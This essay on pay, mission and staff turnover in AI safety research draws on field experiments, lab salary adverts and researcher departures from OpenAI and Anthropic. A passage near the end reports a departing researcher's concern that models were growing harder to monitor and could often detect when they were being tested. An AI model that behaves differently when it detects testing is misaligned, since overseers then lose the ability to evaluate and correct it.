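*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by the economist Erika Deserranno (2019) on recruitment in Uganda for a nonprofit job that combined commercial activity with promoting health. When people expected higher earnings, candidates who cared about helping others were less likely to apply.

She also found that health promoters who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to leave within two years than the rest. An employer that exaggerates future pay can therefore deter committed candidates from applying and later lose recruits who feel misled.

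### Career prospects in Zambia

Ashraf and colleagues tracked how well recruits in Zambia performed once they started work. In 2010 the Zambian government was creating a new post for health workers in remote villages, where charities had often relied on volunteers. Officials wanted skilled applicants but worried that people who saw themselves as civil servants would lose touch with their communities.

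Ashraf and colleagues randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. In one, recruitment posters invited people to "gain skills and boost your career" and mentioned later jobs such as nurse and clinical officer. In the other, posters asked whether people wanted to serve their community. Neither poster mentioned pay, so the experiment tested the effect of promising a career rather than a higher wage.

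Selection panels interviewed 1,585 applicants. Those who had seen the career poster scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on exams and were more ambitious. On average they seemed less committed to their communities, although the difference was not statistically significant. Among the applicants with the best exam results, the two groups were equally committed.

People with better alternatives have to care more about a job to apply for it. Suppose a safety nonprofit raises its salary from $300,000 to $450,000. Before the raise, a researcher who could earn $500,000 elsewhere would apply only if she valued the work at $200,000 a year or more. Now she only has to value it at $50,000, so some less committed people with similar prospects will apply. But someone who could earn $1 million still has to value the work at $550,000 or more. If she applies, she is probably both very able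 and very committed.

The effect of higher pay on commitment therefore depends on how an employer chooses among its applicants. A nonprofit that picked at random would hire more of the less committed applicants, but one that picked the most able could gain talent without losing commitment. The Zambian panels mostly chose on ability. Ranking in the top three on exam results raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15–19 percentage points, compared with 3–7 points for ranking in the top three on commitment.

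Once hired, everyone received the same information about career prospects and trained together for a year, so any later difference in performance should come from who applied. The health workers recruited with the career poster visited 29% more households and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, about 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

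Health workers who came for a career were no more likely to leave than the others. By 2019, only five of the 307 health workers who had started the job had applied for the training they needed to move up. The people who came for a career did not quickly use the job to get a better one, although few of them can have had the career the poster seemed to promise.

### What an offer suggests about the job

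Applicants often know little about a new job, and they may use the pay to work out what it involves. The work in Uganda was partly commercial, so applicants could have taken high earnings as a sign that selling mattered more than helping people. Someone who mainly wanted to improve her neighbours' health would then have had a reason not to apply.

People committed to the mission had little reason to object to the offers in Mexico or Zambia. In Mexico, the programme had the same purpose at every site, and an extra 1,250 pesos a month did not make helping poor communities look like a business. In Zambia, the career poster told applicants that they would be joining the government's health service, where a more senior job could let them help even more people.

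The three experiments also differed in other ways, including employer, country and measures of commitment, so this explanation isn't certain. It does fit Bénabou and Tirole's theory that workers treat a reward as information about a task.

On this view, a nonprofit known for testing dangerous AI models could raise salaries without making anyone doubt its purpose. A lab might find this harder when hiring for an alignment job that also involves improving products. If it offered an unusually large bonus tied to a product launch, an applicant committed to safety could reasonably suspect that safety would come second. The lab could reduce this suspicion by offering the same total pay entirely as salary and describing the research in detail.

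### Researchers with very high outside offers

The participants in these experiments had much less money at stake than AI researchers do. On Mechanical Turk, workers accepted about two cents less to work for a responsible employer. In the first Zurich experiment, a participant who refused every immoral job gave up roughly 45 francs over the whole session. People may give up that much to keep a clear conscience and still accept work they dislike for an extra $300,000 a year.

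The percentages may not hold at much higher salaries either. The Brazilian average of 10% would be $60,000 a year on a $600,000 salary if people give up a fixed share of their pay, but they may instead give up a fixed sum, and none of these experiments shows which. Burbano's top-rated workers and Brazil's most educated job-seekers responded most strongly, which suggests able people may care more about an employer's conduct. But these workers were not rich, and being well rated or educated is different from having a very large outside offer.

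The evidence that higher pay need not reduce commitment may carry over better to AI safety. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and the two wages offered were close to what applicants had earned before, so some could have applied purely for the money. A safety nonprofit that pays $400,000 to people who could earn $1 million at a lab is unlikely to attract many people who apply purely for the money.

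The risk is greater among people whose other offers pay less. A graduate whose best other offer is $200,000 would find a $400,000 nonprofit job attractive even if she cared nothing about safety. A nonprofit that pays both junior and senior staff well therefore has more reason to check the motives of its junior applicants, who also have shorter track records to judge from.

The Mexican estimate of supply elasticity is a poor guide to how many more researchers a nonprofit could attract by raising pay, because it describes the effect of a one-third raise on people for whom the new wage was a good one. A nonprofit that raised its pay from $300,000 to $400,000 might attract almost nobody with a $1 million offer, since they would still give up $600,000, but it could attract many people whose other offers were around $450,000.

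## Pay and movement among AI employers

In 2026 OpenAI advertised about the same salaries for safety research as for work on making its models more capable. Anthropic advertised much lower salaries for alignment research than for some of its capabilities teams. Each job advert gives a salary range for a particular team, so readers can compare pay across research topics within one company. But the adverts leave out the value of shares, and a range doesn't show what people on the team earn.

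### Advertised salaries

In November 2026 OpenAI was advertising two similar research posts in San Francisco. The *Researcher, Alignment* would test whether models follow human intent, and the *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* would join the team behind the reasoning models o1 and o3. Both salaries started at $295,000, with a maximum of $500,000 for the alignment post and $445,000 for the reasoning post.

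OpenAI's other safety posts include *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, on a team that trains AI agents to avoid harmful actions. Its capabilities posts include *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, on a team that wants AI systems to carry out OpenAI's own research. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* is on a team that improves models before release, and *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026) is on a team that prepares pretraining data.

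Anthropic's job post *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) covers ways to oversee and control very capable models, and its *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) covers ways to detect misuse. Among its capabilities posts, *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) is about teaching models to write software by rewarding good code, and *Research Engineer, Pretraining* is about developing new language models. Google DeepMind's posts are *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind*.

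| Employer | Post | Type | Advertised | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment | Safety | November 2026 | $295,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | Safety | September 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | Safety | Undated | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Pretraining safety | Safety | Undated | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment science | Safety | Undated | $250,000–$445,000 |
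| OpenAI | Reasoning | Capabilities | November 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Automating AI research | Capabilities | August 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Post-training | Capabilities | June 2026 | $295,000–$555,000 |
| OpenAI | Pretraining data | Capabilities | May 2026 | $445,000–$555,000 |
| OpenAI | Post-training, personal AGI | Capabilities | Undated | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Post-training, context agent | Capabilities | Undated | $250,000–$380,000 |
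| Anthropic | Alignment | Safety | June 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Safeguards Labs, senior staff | Safety | July 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning for code | Capabilities | August 2026 | $500,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capabilities | Mid-2026 | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety and alignment | Safety | August 2026 | $174,000–$253,000 |
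| Google DeepMind | Frontier AI research | Capabilities | Undated | $147,000–$211,000 |

### No clear discount at OpenAI

The midpoints of OpenAI's five safety pay ranges average $385,000, and those of its six capabilities pay ranges average about $403,000. The safety average is 4.5% lower, but the whole difference comes from the pretraining data post. Without that post, the capabilities average is $384,000.

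Misalignment research, pretraining safety, reasoning and automated research all have the same pay range, $295,000–$445,000. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026) offered early-career researchers a flat $295,000, which is also the minimum for six of the eleven posts in the table. OpenAI therefore seems to use something like a common pay scale, with pay depending more on experience and skill than on research topic.

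A common pay scale can hide how much salary researchers would give up to work on alignment, because those who would accept less still get the standard rate for their level.

The agent safety post pays at least $380,000, which is $85,000 more than the minimum for the alignment post. OpenAI tells applicants they don't need safety experience and lists quantitative research among the suitable backgrounds. It may be paying more to recruit people who aren't already committed to safety, or the post may be more senior.

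### A growing gap at Anthropic

Anthropic advertises salaries of up to $500,000 for alignment research and at least $500,000 for reinforcement learning on code. The midpoint of the alignment range is $425,000, which is 37% below the midpoint for reinforcement learning on code ($675,000) and 29% below the midpoint for pretraining ($600,000).

The gap was smaller at the start of the year. In January 2026 Anthropic offered alignment researchers $315,000–$340,000, while the range in its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* listing was $340,000–$425,000, so the alignment midpoint was 14% lower. By March Anthropic had raised the alignment range to $350,000–$500,000, and in April the range in its *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* listing was $500,000–$850,000. Between January and the middle of the year, the midpoint rose by 30% for alignment and 57% for pretraining.

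The pay gap between alignment and pretraining grew from $55,000 to $175,000, or from 14% to 29%. Neither figure would have changed this way if alignment researchers simply gave up a fixed sum or a fixed share of pay. In Rosen's model, the gap would grow like this if training stronger models had become more profitable. Anthropic may instead have widened the pretraining range to cover more senior people, in which case pay for any one person may have changed much less.

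The posts also need different skills. Anthropic asks alignment applicants for significant engineering or machine-learning experience and some familiarity with safety research. It asks applicants for the code post for strong software engineering and deep expertise in Python, and prefers those who know how to make programs run fast on AI chips. People with the skills for the code post may have better outside offers, so part of the pay gap may reflect those skills rather than a discount for alignment work. Comparing offers from both teams to the same person would help separate the two explanations, as Stern's comparison did for biologists.

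Anthropic's safety salaries can exceed $500,000. The Safeguards Labs post pays up to $850,000, the same maximum as the two capabilities posts, although its title restricts it to senior staff and above. Anthropic also promises that researchers on the team will define their own projects and decide when to abandon an idea. Senior researchers often get both high pay and such freedom, for the same reason that Stern's most able biologists did, whereas people in the model by Aghion and colleagues accept lower pay in exchange for freedom.

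The pay gap between Anthropic's teams probably isn't due to some staff accepting less because of the company's mission either, since Anthropic looks for commitment to that mission in capabilities staff too. Anthropic asks applicants for reinforcement learning engineering jobs why they want to work there, and says on the application form that it values the answer highly.

### What shares do to the gaps

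Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that most frontier lab researchers receive roughly $1 million a year in total compensation. This ballpark figure is based on Levels.fyi pay reports for two grades of OpenAI researcher. OpenAI's advertised salaries are typically around $400,000, so shares and bonuses would add about $600,000.

Shares can narrow the percentage pay gap between two teams at one lab. Suppose Anthropic gives its alignment researchers and its code researchers $600,000 each in shares. At the midpoints, their total pay is then $1,025,000 and $1,275,000, and the gap falls from 37% to 20%. But if Anthropic grants shares in proportion to salary, the gap stays at 37%. Anthropic doesn't state the size of share grants in its adverts.

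Shares widen the pay gap between labs and nonprofits. A nonprofit that paid $400,000 would match a typical OpenAI salary, but its researchers would still earn 60% less once shares are included. If OpenAI's share price then doubled, they would earn 75% less, and if it halved, 43% less. Two people who turned down identical packages a year apart could therefore have given up very different amounts.

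Shares may also appeal most to people who care about something other than money. Anthropic offers to match some of the equity that its staff donate, so a researcher who plans to give most of her shares to safety nonprofits can direct more money to them than the shares are worth. She may have a stronger reason to join the lab than someone who would keep the shares, even if the nonprofits would rather have hired her.

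### Gaps between employers

The largest differences are between employers. The midpoint for Google DeepMind's safety job is $213,500, about half the midpoint for alignment at Anthropic. Since both jobs are in safety, the topic can't explain the difference. The Google DeepMind job may be more junior, or Google may pay a larger part of total compensation in shares and bonuses. Shares in Google's publicly traded parent company, Alphabet, are also easier to sell than shares in a private company, so a cautious researcher might accept fewer of them.

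At Google DeepMind, the safety post pays 19% more than the frontier research post. The difference probably reflects seniority, because the preferred experience for the frontier research post is only two years of coding.

University pay is much lower still. Epoch AI estimates that a postdoctoral researcher in AI earns around $50,000, and that tenure-track professors earn somewhere between postdocs and superstar researchers. Even Anthropic's research fellows, who receive a stipend of $3,850 a week, would earn about four times a postdoc's pay over a full year.

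Government institutes in Britain have to compete with lab salaries in London. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist* lists a range of £260,000–£370,000 for alignment research there. If researchers would accept 5–25% less than the midpoint to work in government, the UK AI Security Institute would have to pay them about £236,000–£299,000, even if Anthropic's shares were worth nothing. This helps explain why 80,000 Hours considers pay a handicap for the institutes.

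Bonuses can be a large part of total pay at a trading firm, as shares are at a lab, so comparing advertised salaries may reveal little about what a researcher turns down. Bonuses are paid in cash, while shares may rise or fall in value before she can sell them.

### Why a few researchers earn tens of millions

Superstar researchers earn more than $30 million a year, according to Epoch AI. Drawing on the "superstar effect", another of Rosen's ideas, Epoch AI thinks they could earn this much more than their colleagues without being vastly better at the work.

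The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one. Film acting meets both conditions, since any number of people can watch the same film and two lesser actors can't replace a star. Truck driving doesn't meet the first, since a driver serves one client at a time. In American labour statistics, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

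AI research also meets both conditions. An improvement to one model can reach nearly a billion users at once. At a hypothetical lab that earns $20 billion a year, a researcher who is a tenth better than a colleague, and so raises revenue by 1.1% instead of 1%, is worth $20 million a year more to the lab.

Hiring more people doesn't make up for a difference in talent, because labs have limited computing power. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar would get useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Adding more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two insights.

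Epoch AI mentions other reasons for very high pay. Labs see themselves in a race for an enormous prize, so they may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many also manage teams. Labs may also overestimate how much researcher quality matters. Nobody has a good measure of that quality, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the superstar effect.

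If Epoch AI is right, a safety nonprofit that can't afford a superstar may lose much less in research quality than the difference in pay suggests. This is most likely for research that needs little computing power, where several good people can pursue different ideas at once. It is less likely for alignment experiments on the largest models, where a team gets few attempts and one person's judgement about what to try could matter a lot.

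### When a refusal is a sacrifice

In 2025 Meta allegedly offered top OpenAI researchers packages worth $100 million. Epoch AI cites the offers as an example of how the race between labs pushes up pay. If a researcher turned one down for the sake of her employer's mission or her own research, the amount she gave up depends on the shares she already had as well as the size of the offer.

Suppose Meta's $100 million would be paid over four years, and by leaving she would lose unvested equity worth $60 million over the same period. If her salary is the same at both companies, she gives up $40 million by staying. But if she expects her shares to double in value, staying pays more, at $120 million, so she could refuse Meta's offer without caring about the mission.

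She keeps her vested shares if she leaves, so they don't make the offer less generous, but they do make her richer, so extra money matters less to her. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, gaining $100 million amounts to about 4.4 doublings for someone with $5 million and only one for someone with $100 million. A refusal by the first person is therefore much stronger evidence of attachment to her work.

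Vested shares can also give a researcher a selfish reason to stay. If her move would help a competitor and hurt her current employer, the shares she kept could fall in value.

The most informative refusals would come from people with few savings, little unvested equity and a firm written offer. Unvested shares make it cheaper to refuse Meta's offer, because employees lose them if they leave. For the same reason, someone who gives up valuable unvested shares for a lower-paid job also provides good evidence.

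### Where AI workers go

Records of job moves show which employers attract AI workers, but not why. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to map moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI-related jobs by searching titles and descriptions for AI terms, and counted a move when someone left such a job for any job at another company. They mapped the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia separately.

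AI workers increasingly went to the same few companies. Among companies that attracted any AI workers, the top tenth received 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The share for other workers stayed near 83%, so the concentration of AI hiring was approaching that of other hiring.

Li and colleagues also find that companies that had attracted more AI workers in the past went on to attract disproportionately more. They estimate that in the United States, a company that had already attracted ten times as many AI workers as another would attract about eleven times as many new ones. For other workers, the figure would be about nine times. The larger company might have more appealing colleagues, higher pay or just more vacancies, and the records don't show how much each factor matters.

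However, the leading companies changed quite often. Li and colleagues define the core as the most central 10% of companies in the network. A company is central if it attracts people from other central companies. In the United States, about 27% of the AI core dropped out in an average year, compared with under 10% for other kinds of work. An AI employer's appeal to researchers can therefore fade quickly, and a newcomer has a better chance of becoming a leading employer than in most industries.

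A company whose position in the network improved by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after adjustment for factors such as its assets and the size of its AI workforce. This may partly be because investors and AI workers are drawn to the same promising companies. But experienced recruits also bring knowledge from their previous employers, which may be part of what labs pay for.

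American AI workers in finance moved to technology companies more often than the moves of other finance workers would predict. This fits earlier evidence that high tech competes with finance for workers with advanced skills. But the finance category includes banks such as JPMorgan Chase, so the finding is weak evidence about quantitative trading firms. The data also end in 2022, before the current competition for frontier researchers, and cover AI jobs at companies as varied as Walmart and General Motors. They are a better guide to how AI workers move in general than to who is now joining or leaving a particular lab.

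### Pay, posts and preferences

The best estimate of technical safety staff is still the LessWrong post's figure of about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide in 2025. A job site that carries Anthropic's adverts lists the company as having 5,001–10,000 employees, and even the lower figure is more than eight times the size of the whole technical safety field. Many of those employees do no research on models, so Anthropic's capabilities staff is smaller than its total headcount.

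A precise count of safety researchers would depend on how one classifies people whose work serves both safety and capabilities. OpenAI tells applicants for its reasoning team that they will advance both alignment and capabilities, and Anthropic describes its reinforcement learning work in a similar way. Counting only people on teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names would give a low figure, while counting everyone whose work makes models somewhat safer would include much of the capabilities staff.

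However one counts, the imbalance between alignment and capabilities staff could come from pay, from the number of posts that employers open, or from researchers' preferences. In a hypothetical lab with 100 equally able researchers, 40 would choose alignment if it paid the same as capabilities work. If the lab opens only 15 alignment posts, the other 25 end up on capabilities teams. Raising alignment pay would then increase the lab's costs without adding any alignment researchers.

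Now suppose the lab opens 50 alignment posts. At equal pay it can fill only 40, so researchers' preferences now limit hiring, and the lab has to pay extra to fill the last ten. If it instead pays alignment staff 30% less, perhaps only ten of the 40 will accept, and most of the posts will stay empty because of pay.

OpenAI's similar salaries suggest that pay, excluding shares, is not the main reason for an imbalance there. The company is willing to hire agent safety researchers with no safety background, which suggests that the team is short of experienced candidates rather than posts, though it may just want people with different skills.

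The salary gap at Anthropic is harder to interpret. If the company can fill its alignment posts while paying much less than on other teams, it probably has enough willing applicants, and more would join if it opened more posts. The number of posts can limit people's choices. Applicants for alignment research list the teams that interest them on the application form, and Anthropic won't proceed if none of those teams is hiring.

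In April 2026 Anthropic's *Join our team* listed alignment roles in San Francisco and London, several roles in safeguards, and others in pretraining and computer vision. The number of adverts doesn't show how many people a lab wants to hire, because one advert can lead to many hires. For example, Anthropic uses a single advert to recruit for several areas of its code team.

A lab could learn more from its own hiring records. If alignment posts stay vacant for a long time and attract few qualified applicants, that would suggest that pay or preferences are keeping researchers away. If each post attracts many qualified applicants, and some of them then accept capabilities jobs, that would suggest that the lab has opened too few alignment posts.

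### Which gaps could a discount cover?

Most of the pay discounts researchers have found in other fields are between 5% and 25%. They include about 5% for Swedish men who moved into sustainable industries and about 24% for biologists whose employers let them publish. The table compares that range with pay gaps in AI. The comparisons that include shares use the rough figure of $600,000 a year, and the nonprofit salary is an invented example.

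| Comparison | Pay gap | Could a 5–25% discount cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safety and capabilities salaries | 4.5% | Yes |
| Anthropic: alignment and pretraining salaries, January 2026 | 14% | Yes |
| Anthropic: alignment and pretraining salaries, mid-2026 | 29% | Not quite |
| Anthropic: alignment and code salaries | 37% | No |
| Anthropic: alignment and code pay, with equal shares | 20% | Yes |
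| A nonprofit paying $400,000 and a lab paying $1 million in total | 60% | No |
| A postdoc on $50,000 and a lab researcher on $1 million | 95% | No |

A discount could account for most of the pay gaps between teams at one lab, although differences in skill or seniority could also produce them. The gaps between employers are much larger. A nonprofit competing with a $1 million package would have to pay $750,000 to bring a typical researcher's pay cut down to 25%.

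A nonprofit that offers both the right to publish and a purpose its staff believe in might get a pay discount for each. If the biologists' 24% discount for publishing and the average Swedish gap of 8.4% for sustainable work applied one after the other, the combined discount would be about 30%, and the nonprofit would still need to pay nearly $700,000.

A small nonprofit that pays much less than an AI lab can still hire the few researchers who are far more committed than average, or who think the lab's shares are worth less than the lab does. A nonprofit that plans to grow quickly could run out of such researchers.

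All of this assumes that people give up a fixed share of their pay. The biologists' discount was worth about $15,000 a year in the late 1990s, or perhaps $30,000 today. If AI researchers would give up the same sum rather than the same share, that sum would cover the average gap of about $18,000 between OpenAI's safety and capabilities salaries, but none of the other gaps in the table.

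## Departures when an employer's mission changes

A researcher who takes lower pay to serve a cause depends on her employer to keep serving it, because her contract sets her salary but rarely lets her enforce the mission. If the mission changes, she still earns the lower salary but loses part of her reason for accepting it.

Suppose a researcher turns down $700,000 a year at a trading firm for $500,000 at a lab because she values the lab's mission at $250,000 a year. The lab job is then worth $50,000 a year more to her than the trading job. Three years later, the lab drops a safety commitment that mattered to her, and she now values its mission at only $100,000 a year. If the trading firm still wants her, staying at the lab leaves her $100,000 a year worse off. She can stop that loss by leaving, but she can't recover the $600,000 in pay she gave up over the three years.

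In Besley and Ghatak's model, a lab whose mission changes could keep a researcher by raising her pay. Thompson and Bunderson (2003), in *Violations of Principle*, explain why that may not be enough. They start from the psychological contract, which is what an employee believes she and her employer owe each other, written down or not. Earlier research had concentrated on pay and on longer-term support such as training and job security, and they add a commitment to a cause. An employer can break that commitment while treating the employee herself well, so a raise may not repair the damage. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

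The cost to an employer when its mission changes may also depend on what staff think it has become. In the Zurich experiments, honest participants wanted extra pay to do harm but would not accept lower pay to do good. If AI researchers are similar, a lab that began to look like an ordinary technology company might lose few of them, while one that began to look dangerous would have to pay much more to keep them.

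An employer's mission often changes gradually, and each step may be too small to justify leaving. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher there, wrote at the time that the new arm had worried him because the nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He accepted the change after studying its safeguards and hearing that many colleagues had raised the same concerns, and he stayed for another five years.

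### Leaving or speaking up

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond to an organisation's decline. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. They learn more from voice, though it takes effort and may fail. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Managers also have more reason to listen if the critics could credibly go elsewhere.

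Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation can lose its best critics just when it needs them. If the three members of an alignment team who object most strongly to a weaker safety policy move to a rival lab, managers will hear only the milder objections of those who remain. The rival gains three committed researchers, so the field may lose little.

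But Hirschman also described a reason for the most committed people to stay. Someone who leaves a government or an AI lab, unlike someone who switches car brands, still has to live with what it does, so the worse it behaves, the more she may feel she has to stay and limit the damage. Hirschman warned that this reasoning can become an excuse for never resigning. He also discussed officials in the Johnson administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could then discount them, while the officials felt they had done their duty by objecting.

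### Civil servants under a new president

Governments offer better data on this than AI labs because a new president changes the mission for thousands of employees on a known date. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees left in large numbers when the presidency changed party. Career civil servants did not, so at any time many of them were working for a president from the party opposed to their own.

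Procurement officers who stayed under a president of the other party seem to have worked less well. Spenkuch and colleagues compared contracts that the same officer handled under presidents of each party, and found that cost overruns were on average 8% higher when the president was from the other party. An overrun of $100,000 under a president of the officer's own party would be about $108,000 under one from the other party. Because the comparison follows the same officer, lasting differences in ability can't explain the gap. Spenkuch and colleagues think lower morale is the most likely explanation.

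Senior staff respond differently. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) followed federal careers from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. It also found signs that some executives one level down stayed longer, perhaps because they hoped for the vacant posts. The two studies are compatible, since senior officials are a small part of the civil service. They also have more influence to lose, and many are close to retirement.

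The quality of work at a lab could therefore still fall after a change of mission, even if few people leave. The 8% figure may not apply to AI labs. Civil servants have secure jobs and can expect another change of president within a few years, while a researcher who dislikes her lab's direction may see no reason to expect a reversal. She also has much better offers elsewhere.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

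In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy. By then OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft and begun selling access to its language model GPT-3. Many accounts describe the split as a protest against the Microsoft deal, but Dario Amodei has denied this and says the group wanted to pursue its own vision instead of arguing with someone else's.

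The founders gave up well-paid jobs, and any unvested shares, for a start-up with no product. The choice turned out to be extremely profitable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Nobody could have counted on that in 2021, so the founders' present wealth doesn't show that they left for money. But founders keep control of their company and a large stake in it, so their choice is weak evidence of how much pay an ordinary employee would give up.

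### The end of the Superalignment team

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Tech Brew, citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team got only about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Because the promise covered four years, a low share in the first year did not strictly break it, but the researchers needed the computing power to do their jobs.

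The team's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote in a public post that products had come to take priority over safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

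Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. He may have given up unvested shares, but Anthropic could also pay him well. Researchers lose much less money by leaving when they can join a rival with a similar mission, so a move like his is better evidence of which mission a researcher prefers than of how much pay he would sacrifice for it.

Sutskever's reasons are harder to separate. He helped lead the board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, according to Fortune (2024). He spent six months in a diminished role after Altman's return, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), and then founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. He may have left because of the company's direction, his loss of influence, or a wish to run his own laboratory.

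Others on OpenAI's safety staff left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, estimated that summer that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the risks of very advanced AI had gone. He thought they were giving up one by one rather than acting together. He told Fortune (2024) that researchers who tried to publish on those risks had faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company considered fit to publish. If so, these researchers lost autonomy as well as a mission, and it is unclear from their departures which loss mattered more.

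### Exit agreements and vested shares

Kokotajlo's departure also drew attention to the agreements OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024* summarises articles on these agreements by Kelsey Piper of Vox. The agreements barred people from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares that had already vested.

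Unvested equity discourages people from leaving, but these terms also discouraged them from speaking after they had left. In Hirschman's framework, they let people exit only if they gave up their voice. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His willingness to lose that much for the right to criticise a former employer is unusually strong evidence of a motive other than money, and most employees will never face such a clear choice.

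Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed by the terms, and that the company would change them. OpenAI then released former staff from most of these promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The threat could have silenced people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they couldn't be sure in advance that the company would back down. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell without its cooperation, which can give former staff a reason to stay on good terms with it.

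### A team closes and its members stay

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company split up his team, which had advised on readiness for very advanced AI. He said he expected to have more impact in the nonprofit sector, where he would be more independent and freer to publish. OpenAI offered to support his work. Although he cited autonomy, he left while OpenAI was reportedly planning to become a more conventional for-profit company.

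By then OpenAI had set up another group, the Mission Alignment team, to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits humanity. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, 16 months after forming it, and moved its members to other groups, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the company described the change as routine reorganisation.

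Closing the team did not lead to a visible wave of resignations. Its members may have agreed with OpenAI that they could serve the mission just as well on other teams, or disagreed and stayed for other reasons. A team's closure is therefore a poor measure of how many people an employer has disappointed.

Around the same time, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who had joined OpenAI in 2024, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay. She objected to the company's advertising plans. Her case is closer to what Thompson and Bunderson describe, because she objected to a particular change in how the company would treat its users rather than to her own working conditions.

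### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. This was capabilities work, though relevant to safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that he accused OpenAI's staff of not grasping what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

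In February of that year, Anthropic had changed its safety policy, removing a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe.

But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he joined after it had dropped the pledge. He also told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He was worried about what the race would lead it to do later, and about models that were becoming harder to monitor and could often detect when someone was testing them. He became less confident that a company could carry out the mission he had joined for, though the mission itself may not have changed.

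Mills reports that staff had to stay for six months before their first shares vested, so Coxon left two months too early to receive any. Anthropic hasn't said how large his grant was. If it had been worth $600,000 a year, Epoch AI's rough figure for shares and bonuses at OpenAI, two more months would have earned him about $300,000 in shares on top of his salary. Anthropic was also close to a stock market listing that could have made the shares easier to sell. His timing makes money an unlikely motive for leaving. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years at a company, presumably with vested shares.

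Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which may have made it easier for him to give up shares in Anthropic. His OpenAI shares also gave him a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI, yet he criticised it more harshly than Anthropic.

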